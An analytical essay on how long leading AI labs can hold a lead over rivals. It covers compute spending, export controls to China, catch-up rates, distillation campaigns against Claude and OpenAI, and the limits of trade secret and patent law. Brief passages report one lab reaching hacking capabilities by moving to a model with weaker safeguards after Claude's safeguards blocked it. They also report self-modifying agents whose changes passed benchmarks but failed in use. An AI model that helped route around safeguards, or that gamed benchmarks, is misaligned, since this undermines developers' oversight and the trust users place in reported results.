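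This matters because once a leader has found out what works, followers may be able to skip much of the exploration and put more of their compute into final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's share does not. MiniMax's share also drops to about 12% without one family of video models. Three companies are too few to settle the question, and Denain and Wu treat their evidence as inconclusive.

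### Fixed costs and the number of competitors

Research is a fixed cost that doesn't grow with the number of users. If two companies each spend $10 billion on research, the cost is $10 per user for one with a billion users and $100 for one with 100 million. The larger company can charge less, or charge the same and spend more on its next model. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argued that AI developers have large economies of scale and scope, which may concentrate the market even though competition among the leaders was fierce.

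AI companies benefit less from scale than ordinary software companies do, because every answer uses computing power. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to running models for users, and that half grows with use. The company can spread the cost of the other half, which went to research, over more customers.

The fixed cost also has no natural limit. A railway company needs only one line between two cities, whereas an AI company can nearly always spend more to get a better model. When the market grows, the existing labs may respond with bigger research budgets, leaving new companies no more room than before. This would keep the number of leading labs small, but it wouldn't by itself keep any one of them ahead. All five labs in the table are within a factor of three of each other.

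### When a lead pays for itself

The reinvestment loop in RAND's model is a stronger argument for a lasting lead. Income from a lead buys hardware, the hardware lets the leader use AI more widely, and wider use improves the technology. When a shortage of hardware limits the use of AI and capital adjusts quickly, the gap between two economies widens on its own if

βμ > λₓ(λₕ + μ)

- **β** is how much wider use of AI speeds up improvement in the technology.
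- **μ** is how strongly extra income raises investment in AI hardware.
- **λₓ** is the λ of RAND's technology equation, which is negative if the technology gap tends to close by itself.
- **λₕ** is the equivalent term for the hardware gap.

The left side of the condition measures the loop, and the right side measures the forces that close the gaps. RAND gives illustrative values for several scenarios, two of which show how the condition works.

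| | Flywheel scenario | Stable-gap scenario |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| μ | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| λₓ and λₕ | −0.2 each | −0.15 each |
| βμ | 0.09 | 0.010 |
| λₓ(λₕ + μ) | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| What happens to the gap | It widens | It narrows |

The follower gains little in the second scenario. Solving the equations with those values shows that the gap would eventually take about 32 years to halve, compared with less than five years without the loop. A leader can therefore keep most of its advantage for decades even if it falls short of RAND's condition.

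The flywheel scenario sets μ, which represents AI infrastructure spending as a share of national income, at the top of RAND's range. That range runs from 0.3%, roughly business as usual, to 10%, comparable to a wartime mobilisation. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected AI spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, a little over 2% of American output. With the other stable-gap values unchanged, the gap would start to widen only if μ rose above about 6%.

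However, the model omits the direct effect of hardware on research, which grows stronger as AI takes over research. Suppose AI did all the research, so that progress was proportional to the number of chips, and algorithmic efficiency tripled every year. If half of that progress counted towards technology in general, as RAND assumes elsewhere, the direct effect would add about 0.55 to β. The threshold for μ would then fall from 6% to about 2.5%, close to what American companies already spend.

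That estimate is rough, and β has no empirical basis. Still, the estimate suggests how automated research could turn an ordinary spending advantage into a growing one, even if AI progress never became self-sustaining. The same loop is harder to apply to individual companies. They spend a far larger share of their income on chips than countries do, but their rivals catch up faster and can raise money from investors.

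### How quickly the advantage wears off

Past spending gives a leader little protection while the stock of chips is growing so fast. OpenAI's computing power rose from about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, so nearly 80% of it was less than a year old. A rival that matched only that year's additions would have had most of OpenAI's capacity. A leader's ability to keep raising money on this scale protects it more than the chips it already owns.

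Late buyers also get better chips. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) estimates that hardware performance at a given cost doubles every two years, which could weaken the leader's advantage. RAND's economic model doesn't test this effect, because it doesn't let a newcomer start with better equipment than the leader's. Raising the maximum annual depreciation of capital from 12% to 25% barely changed the model's results, but depreciation in the model only affects how quickly the capital gap follows the income gap.

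Better algorithms cut the cost of entry much faster than better chips do. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a $500 million training run would cost $83 million after one year and $14 million after two.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model falls 16- to 60-fold a year. A reader objected in a comment that this estimate depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Such models are easy to match with much less compute, so the sixfold figure is probably a better guide to entry costs in general.

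Competitors that catch up cheaply reach only last year's frontier, and the leader can apply the same algorithms to more chips and train something better. Even so, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* predicts that frontier capabilities will be widely available within a year, which makes it hard to hold a market position with a model that doesn't improve. A leader has to keep paying for new models while its old ones lose value.

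Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

The figure covers all stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that this doesn't rule out the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more.

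By Denain and Wu's method, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $225 million, assuming chips rent for $2 per hour and run at a quarter of their peak speed. Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in roughly two days. Many companies could afford such a run if they knew how to produce a frontier model with it.

Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and labs use most of their research compute to look for better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats investment in compute as a driver of algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in one also slows the other. If that is right, a leader's chips still protect it, but they do so by producing knowledge that can leak to competitors.

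Anthropic evidently sees that knowledge as an advantage. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its peers, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He acknowledged that publishing even these rough figures gave up some competitive advantage.

Investors fund challengers too, so a leader's financial advantage is smaller than it would be if companies could spend only what they earned. Epoch AI's estimates in Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) put Anthropic's 2025 spending at $9.7 billion. Epoch AI cites a projection of $4.5 billion for Anthropic's revenue that year, so outside money must have covered about half of the spending. That money helped Anthropic reach about two-thirds of OpenAI's computing power by the end of the year.

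Investors can also lose patience with a leader. In April 2026, Axios cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for its shares.

A challenger doesn't have to build its own data centres either. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is used outside the leading labs, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A well-funded newcomer could in principle outbid other users for it, but demand has exceeded supply, so companies with long contracts have an advantage that money alone can't quickly remove. The cloud companies are in a safer position than most of their customers, much as Teece's account of complementary assets would predict.

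### Start-ups built around self-improvement

A newcomer might not need to match this spending if self-improvement worked with few chips. Start-ups such as Recursive Superintelligence and Sakana AI have made self-improvement their main goal. Sakana, which is based in Tokyo, has set up a laboratory for it and expects the results to "compound on national, rather than hyperscale, compute budgets".

Sakana's record so far includes several systems that improve some part of AI development:

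- **DiscoPOP** (2024) is a method for training language models on human preferences. A language model invented it by proposing and refining candidates over many rounds.
- **The Darwin Gödel Machine** (2025) keeps a growing family of coding agents that rewrite their own code. It raised its score on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, by 30 percentage points, more than doubling it.
- **ShinkaEvolve** (2025) improves programs by trial and selection. It solved optimisation problems with only 150 samples and found a better way to balance the work inside one type of large model.
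- **ALE-Agent** (2025) came first in a programming contest with 804 human participants.

These results are real, but none of them is a model that competes with the leaders' models. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes the program around a language model but not the model itself, so a better model has to come from someone else. Sakana also acknowledges that some changes its systems made to themselves passed benchmarks and then failed in use.

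The evidence that self-improvement can work with little computing power is also mixed. Sakana AI attributes ALE-Agent's win to the agent learning from its mistakes, not to more computing, but in its summary of the system it credits "massive inference-time scaling", meaning a large amount of computing while the agent worked. ShinkaEvolve's low sample count is better evidence, although small optimisation problems are very different from training a frontier model.

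A start-up that raised $1 billion and spent it all on compute could pay for about four training runs of 10^26 operations, but it could match Anthropic's total compute spending for only nine days. It would therefore need to know already what to train, or find out with far fewer experiments than Anthropic. Sakana plans to publish openly, so if it found a cheap method, the leaders could run it on many more chips. Keeping the method secret would protect a start-up better, until others learned it.

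### Testing the advantage on the United States and China

China is a better test of whether scarce chips hold a follower back, because its AI companies have talent and money but limited access to the best hardware. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI.

Individual sites can differ even more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. In November 2026 Epoch put this at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Huawei site uses 170 megawatts, so it gets roughly half as much computing per megawatt as OpenAI's fleet. Epoch expects the Huawei site to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

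American export controls account for much of the shortage, though they have had gaps from the start. The first rules, in October 2022, banned the H100 but let Nvidia sell the H800, which RAND's commentary describes as equally powerful. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, and the United States took a year to ban them. In December 2024, Washington added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to run large models.

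Smuggling has continued, and trade data cited by Epoch AI suggest that $3 billion worth of chips reached China through Malaysia. Chinese companies also use computing power abroad.

The decision on whether to let China buy Nvidia's more powerful H200 chips matters more than smuggling. Buying three million of them in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

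Huawei cannot fill the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives an overall advantage of about 200-fold in 2026 and about 100-fold in 2028.

Chinese chips can train large models, but with more difficulty than Western ones. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

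A simple calculation shows how long a lag such gaps should cause. Suppose a follower learns of each new algorithm as soon as the leader does and is short only of chips. It can reproduce the leader's present model once more chips and better algorithms have together made up the difference:

lag in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) / ln(yearly growth in the follower's effective compute)

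Effective compute is chips multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If the follower's chips grow 2.5-fold a year, as worldwide additions recently have, and efficiency rises sixfold, its effective compute grows 15-fold. The table also shows the lag if efficiency only triples. Its middle row uses Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, which found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, or over 20 times their average.

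| Leader's advantage in compute | Lag if efficiency rises sixfold a year | Lag if efficiency triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 times (American and Chinese shares of new chips) | 9 months | 12 months |
| 20 times (Anthropic and a smaller Chinese lab) | 13 months | 18 months |
| 100 times (Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2028) | 20 months | 27 months |

The measured lag in spring 2026 was six to eight months, slightly below the top row. Scarce chips are therefore enough to explain why Chinese models trail, and something must be making up part of the shortfall. The explanation may be distillation, or that American labs have used much of their extra computing power for experiments and customers instead of larger training runs, as Kaplan's figures suggest.

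By the same calculation, tighter controls have limited effects, because halving China's computing power would add only three or four months to the lag. At the faster rate of progress, the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would require a 15- to 225-fold advantage in computing power. That is plausible only if China has to rely almost entirely on its own chips, with little smuggling and little access to data centres abroad. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called the chip embargo his company's main constraint, but DeepSeek could still buy or rent Nvidia chips.

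Automated research could make the chip gap matter much more. A follower with a seventh of the chips could run only about a seventh as many AI researchers and experiments. If it had to discover every algorithm itself, its research would proceed at roughly a seventh of the leader's speed, and it would fall further behind every year. The table assumes the opposite extreme, in which every discovery reaches the follower immediately.

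## Estimating how fast rivals can copy

Some discoveries reach followers on the day the leader announces them, while others stay secret for months or years. The delay depends mostly on how the knowledge spreads. The delays in this table are rough judgements.

| Channel | What the follower gets | Usual delay | What the follower still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| News that something works | A reason to try it | None | The method |
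| Published papers | The method | None after publication | Unpublished details and chips |
| Open-weight releases | A finished model | Hours | The training data and usually the training code |
| Staff who change employer | Know-how that nobody wrote down | Months | The old employer's chips and code |
| Distillation | Some of a model's abilities | Weeks to months | The training method, and any model not on sale |
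| Theft | Weights, code or plans | Unpredictable | Chips, and the skill to build the next model |

Leaders can also learn from the papers that followers publish. Moonshot published one of the main ideas behind Kimi K3 in March 2026, four months before the model came out. According to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), the company credits K3's new architecture with making it scale about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. An American lab can apply the same ideas to many more chips, so a follower that publishes may help the leader more than itself.

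Because the best American models are closed, open-weight releases mostly spread Chinese models. A report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees, covered by The Record in November 2026, named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies using them. The models are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Anthropic had argued in May that businesses still adopted them less than the best closed models. Adoption doesn't narrow the technical gap by itself, but it takes away revenue the leader would have spent on more chips.

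Know-how that has to be demonstrated in person moves when the people who have it change jobs. In summer 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and made Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, chief scientist of its new lab. By the next spring Meta had closed most of its gap to the leader, though it also had a huge supply of chips, so the new hires don't account for all of that progress. Researchers also move between countries. Tencent, a Chinese internet company, made the former OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu its chief AI scientist in December 2025.

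Theft could close a gap faster than any other channel, because a thief with a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta had begun sharing them with approved researchers. But at the frontier's recent pace, a stolen model would be 7 ECI points out of date after six months unless the thief also knew how to improve it. None of the 2026 accusations described below involves stolen weights, but a successful theft might never become public, so the record is a poor guide to the risk.

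### How DeepSeek matched o1

When OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, it published the model's test scores and reported that accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time spent reasoning. It kept the training method secret and, partly for competitive reasons, showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes a simple method. The company gave its V3 base model problems whose answers a program could check, and rewarded it for correct answers in the right format. This first version, R1-Zero, was trained without worked examples. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. DeepSeek then used some worked examples and further training to produce R1, which scored 79.8%, about the same as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1's preview and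 46 days after the full version.

OpenAI soon began complaining privately about distillation. In February 2026 it sent a House committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, according to Taipei Times (2026). In April, Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told the same committee that DeepSeek had built R1 through distillation. He noted that DeepSeek's own paper describes using external data. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that a later advisory from the three American security agencies dates DeepSeek's activity to at least late 2024, before R1 came out.

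DeepSeek denies the central charge, that it trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models. It said so to the reviewers for *Nature*, which published a version of the R1 paper in September 2025. It acknowledged that V3 had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by other companies' models.

Other researchers soon got a similar effect with smaller models, so the method works without o1's hidden reasoning. V3 may still have learned enough from OpenAI's answers to give R1 a better start. DeepSeek most likely got the goal from OpenAI, worked out the main method itself and had some help from OpenAI's outputs, though the value of that help is unknown.

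The near-tie didn't last. OpenAI had announced o1's successor, o3, a month before R1 came out. By April 2026 DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier in CAISI's tests. The comparison is loose, because R1 matched o1 mainly on mathematics and coding, while CAISI tested a wider range of skills. But it fits Amodei's view that R1 matched o1 partly because of timing. A follower can probably copy a new idea fastest in the first months, before the leader has spent heavily on it.

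### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Most of the public figures on distillation come from Anthropic. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese labs of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

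In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger numbers. The daily averages below assume that each company spread its exchanges evenly over the period.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
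| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic's estimates of how many Claude responses Alibaba extracted had grown quickly. In June, Anthropic had counted 28 million, according to Ofonagoro (2026) in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

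These counts overstate how much training data the companies collected. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as coming from their own models. They saved at least some of those answers for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

OpenAI described a separate campaign on 30 September. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first activity to early July and says the operators sought its models' hidden reasoning. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reports 16,000 extraction requests from 4,000 accounts. That is less than a thousandth of the exchanges Anthropic attributes to Moonshot, although a request for hidden reasoning may be worth more than an ordinary exchange. Johnson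 (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

Moonshot had already answered similar accusations in July, when American officials said it had distilled Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and attributed its performance to original architecture. He said, for example, that a new training technique made 20 trillion tokens of data as useful as 40 trillion. Another employee, Randy Xian, joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, the time between the public releases of Fable 5 and K3. Outside experts also complained about the lack of evidence, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen,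 2026).

Xian's objection is strong against the claim about Fable 5 but weaker against Anthropic's later accusation, which concerns the older Claude Opus models and a campaign that was under way by May. Huang's denial gets some support from Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI. 李 reports that Ball attacked Moonshot for releasing K3's weights but conceded that distillation could not explain the model's performance.

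Alibaba had not replied to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). A former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime told the newspaper that the Americans were trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later accused SenseTime too, saying it had bought saved conversations with Claude. In September, China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

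Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, which is in account records held by Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic also has a stake in the conclusion because it wants tighter export controls, and it used the February figures to argue that Chinese progress doesn't show that such controls are failing. Still, it says that other companies saw the same actors on their systems, and those who replied mostly dispute what distillation contributed or whether it is wrong. It seems likely that distillation happened on a large scale, but how much it helped is much less certain.

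### What a model's answers can teach

In the R1 paper, DeepSeek tested copying with its own model as the teacher and a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family as the student. Reinforcement learning alone brought the student to 47.0% on AIME 2024. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model on about 800,000 examples, mostly of R1's reasoning, it scored 72.6%.

Copying gave a much better result than repeating the discovery on a small model, with far less computing. The student came within about seven percentage points of R1 but didn't overtake it. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

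Anthropic reports from its own research that distillation can bring large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected. The gains also spread to subjects that the collected answers barely cover. The safeguards that stop Claude from helping with dangerous requests don't transfer.

Distillation doesn't give the follower the leader's training code, its records of failed experiments or its understanding of why a method worked. The follower also needs a good base model and the chips to train it. A lab that relied entirely on distillation would have to start again with each new generation of teacher models, though this can happen quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

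A follower can also use a leader's model as a research assistant. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and study new model architectures, and Z.ai used Claude to write training tasks, filter data and judge its models' answers. This speeds up the follower's research before it has a comparable model, and what it learns stays useful even if it later loses access to the leader's model.

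### Copying when AI does the research

Recursive self-improvement gives the leader a reason to sell less. A model that speeds up the leader's research is valuable even if no customer uses it, and rivals can't distil it without access. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not available to the public. Leading labs also have more reason to keep methods secret if their AI can turn each method into further discoveries. They have strengthened their defences against distillation too, which reportedly helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model.

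But holding a model back doesn't necessarily protect its lead for long. According to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026), Anthropic warned in September that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. Selected partners had first received Mythos Preview in April, so its lead in hacking lasted at most about six months after that release.

According to Anthropic, Z.ai first tried to distil hacking skills from Fable when preparing GLM-5.3, but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. It then turned to the best model of another American lab, which it thought had weaker safeguards. If this account is right, the protection a leader gets from its own safeguards depends partly on its competitors' safeguards.

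Followers also have AI, which has become very good at rebuilding software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes moving about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in more than 800,000 lines of code over about three and a half months. The engineer who did most of the work put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line.

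Sumner and GitHub had the original source code, which a rival usually doesn't. But 404 Media reported that by October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to reconstruct the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, a job that used to take teams of volunteers years. Mostly functional clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products also appeared. So a leader's coding tools and other products built around its models are probably easy to copy now.

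An AI lab's research is harder to copy than a game. TechSpot explained in October that AI agents are well suited to recreating games because a program can automatically compare each attempt with the original. A rival trying to reconstruct a secret training method has only the resulting model's answers to compare with, and each full test of a guess may take weeks of computing.

In Epoch AI's test of automated research, one model had probably seen the paper on the human-designed method, and it came closer to matching that method than the models that had to invent their own. AI can already speed up the work of turning a published idea into working code. Secrecy still protects ideas, but it becomes less effective as models get better at research.

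### Putting a number on it

The channels overlap too much to measure separately, but the total is easy to estimate. If a capability gap holds steady, the follower must be closing it as fast as the leader opens it. Therefore

catch-up rate = leader's yearly progress / size of the gap

The frontier has been rising by about 14 ECI points a year, and the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were about 8 points behind in spring 2026. Dividing 14 by 8 gives a catch-up rate of 1.75 a year, so the follower closes about 15% of the gap each month. The inverse of that rate is the lead in time, about seven months.

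This total includes the follower's own research. If Chinese labs have as much research labour as American ones but a seventh of the chips, Greenblatt's formula puts their independent progress at about 42% of the leader's (one-seventh to the power of 0.45), or 5.8 points a year. Copying must supply the other 8.2 points. Dividing this by the 8-point gap gives a copying rate of about 1.0 a year, or 8.5% of the gap each month.

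The split between research and copying is the weakest part of the estimate. The copying rate would be only 0.5 a year if the follower's own research contributed 10 points a year, and 1.5 if it contributed 2 points. Both rates are several times RAND's central estimate of 15% a year for knowledge in general.

The estimate can be tested over the next year or two. If American labs halve the copying rate by blocking distillation and keeping their best models to themselves, and nothing else changes, the gap should grow from 8 points to about 11 after a year and eventually settle near 16. The lead would grow from seven months to almost ten after a year, and eventually to about fourteen.

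If the gap stayed near 8 points after access had clearly become harder, either the blocked channels mattered less than this calculation assumes or the followers' own AI made up for them. If the gap passed 11 points within a few months, that would suggest followers depended on copying even more than it assumes. Either result would mean little unless chip supplies stayed roughly as they are and the test included unreleased models on both sides.

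ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offers another way to check how much copying depends on distillation. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). The company is not among those that Anthropic accused in September. Distillation accounts for a lot of the copying rate if ByteDance's models fall steadily behind those of Chinese labs that distil and have similar numbers of chips, and for little if they keep up.

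## Judging what intellectual property law can protect

Intellectual property law can slow only some of the copying that helps rivals catch up, because it is generally legal to read a lab's papers, download its open-weight models and hire its researchers. The law applies clearly to theft and less clearly to distillation. The table shows the main legal tools an American lab can use to protect a lead of about seven months.

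| Legal tool | What it can protect | How long it takes | If AI made the invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret law | Training methods, weights, code and plans | Applies at once, but lawsuits take months or years | Still applies |
| Patents | Methods and hardware | About two years to obtain | Available only if a human conceived the invention |
| Copyright | The text of programs, and perhaps weights | Applies at once | Covers only what a human contributed |
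| Terms of service | A model's answers | Apply at once, but are hard to enforce abroad | Still apply |

### Trade secrets

American law protects information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. The law doesn't require a human discoverer, so a training method that an AI agent finds can qualify as easily as one that a person finds. The owner doesn't have to register anything, and the protection lasts as long as the information stays secret.

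Trade secret law in both the US and the EU lets a rival use a method it discovered independently or worked out by studying a lawfully obtained product. DeepSeek probably worked out R1's training method itself. If so, OpenAI had no trade secret claim to that method, however carefully it had hidden its own.

AI makes independent discovery easier, which makes theft harder to prove. If a follower's agents could have found a method within weeks, its use of that method is weak evidence that it stole anything. The remedy may shrink too, because American courts often limit an injunction to the length of the head start that the thief gained. If AI cuts the time a rival would need to discover a method from a year to two months, a ban on using it might also shrink from about a year to two months.

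xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how hard it is to hold a company responsible for what its new employees bring from a rival. Elon Musk's AI company sued in September 2025, after eight of its employees had left for OpenAI. According to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*, xAI accused two of them of stealing source code while they were talking to an OpenAI recruiter. It didn't allege that the recruiter had told them to. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again.

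xAI then asked for six months to gather evidence. Lin refused, because xAI should have investigated before it sued, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. On 15 June she dismissed the amended complaint as well. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced one of the engineers, Xuechen Li, to take its secrets. Asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, Lin held, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). She did not let xAI amend its complaint again.

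The suit lasted almost nine months, longer than a typical lead, and never reached a trial. xAI did better in a separate suit against Li himself, quickly winning an order that temporarily kept him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. A lab can therefore sometimes stop a particular person with particular files, but it can't easily stop a competitor from learning what its former staff know.

California voids most agreements that would stop employees from joining a competitor. Chinese law lets an employer keep senior staff and people who hold its secrets from joining a rival for up to two years, if it compensates them. That limit is more than three times as long as the American lead in AI. Many EU countries also allow such agreements, with their own limits on length and pay.

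### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Criminal cases take even longer. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The material described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains large AI models. Ding had meanwhile founded an AI company in China, and he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

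Prosecutors indicted Ding in March 2024. In January 2026 the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced that a jury had convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding meant his conduct to benefit the Chinese government or knew that it would. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but upheld the trade secret convictions.

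On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). MLex reported in October that Ding was appealing (*Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Ding began copying the documents before OpenAI had released ChatGPT. He was sentenced more than four years later, almost 30 months after his indictment. His lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). If that is right, the theft did little to help any follower, but a competent thief could have used the same documents years before the trial.

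Sanctions may hurt a follower more than imprisoning one engineer. On 19 October the US government sanctioned Ding's company, the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related funds. The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds. They were imposed under a January 2023 law that lets the government punish foreign companies that benefit from stolen trade secrets. Foley & Lardner's *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual Property Theft* explains that lawsuits and prosecutions often fail when the thief or the beneficiary is overseas. Even so, the government took three years to first use the law, in February 2026.

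### What labs patent

Unlike a trade secret, a patent lets its owner stop a rival that made the same invention independently, but the owner must publish how the invention works and name a human inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court refused to let the computer scientist Stephen Thaler name his AI system as the sole inventor. The European Patent Office had also turned him down, and China requires a human inventor too.

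People can still patent inventions they make with AI's help. Guidance from the US patent office in November 2025 treats AI as a tool, much like laboratory equipment. A person must have conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention.

An engineer who thinks of a training method and asks Claude to write the code should pass this test. The method that agents found in Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models might not, because the agents designed every experiment and perhaps no person conceived the method. The patent office normally accepts the inventors an applicant names, so a patent on such a method might look sound until a rival challenged it in court years later.

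The US patent office takes about 26 months on average to decide on an application, and usually publishes it after 18. If the training compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold a year, it falls almost 50-fold in 26 months. Applicants can pay extra for a decision within about a year, but that is still longer than the lead. China's patent office took about 15 months on average to examine an application in 2024. Hard cases take much longer. In September 2025, an appeals panel at the US office was still considering whether patent law could cover a method for training one model on several tasks, which DeepMind had submitted in 2019. The panel sided with DeepMind on that point.

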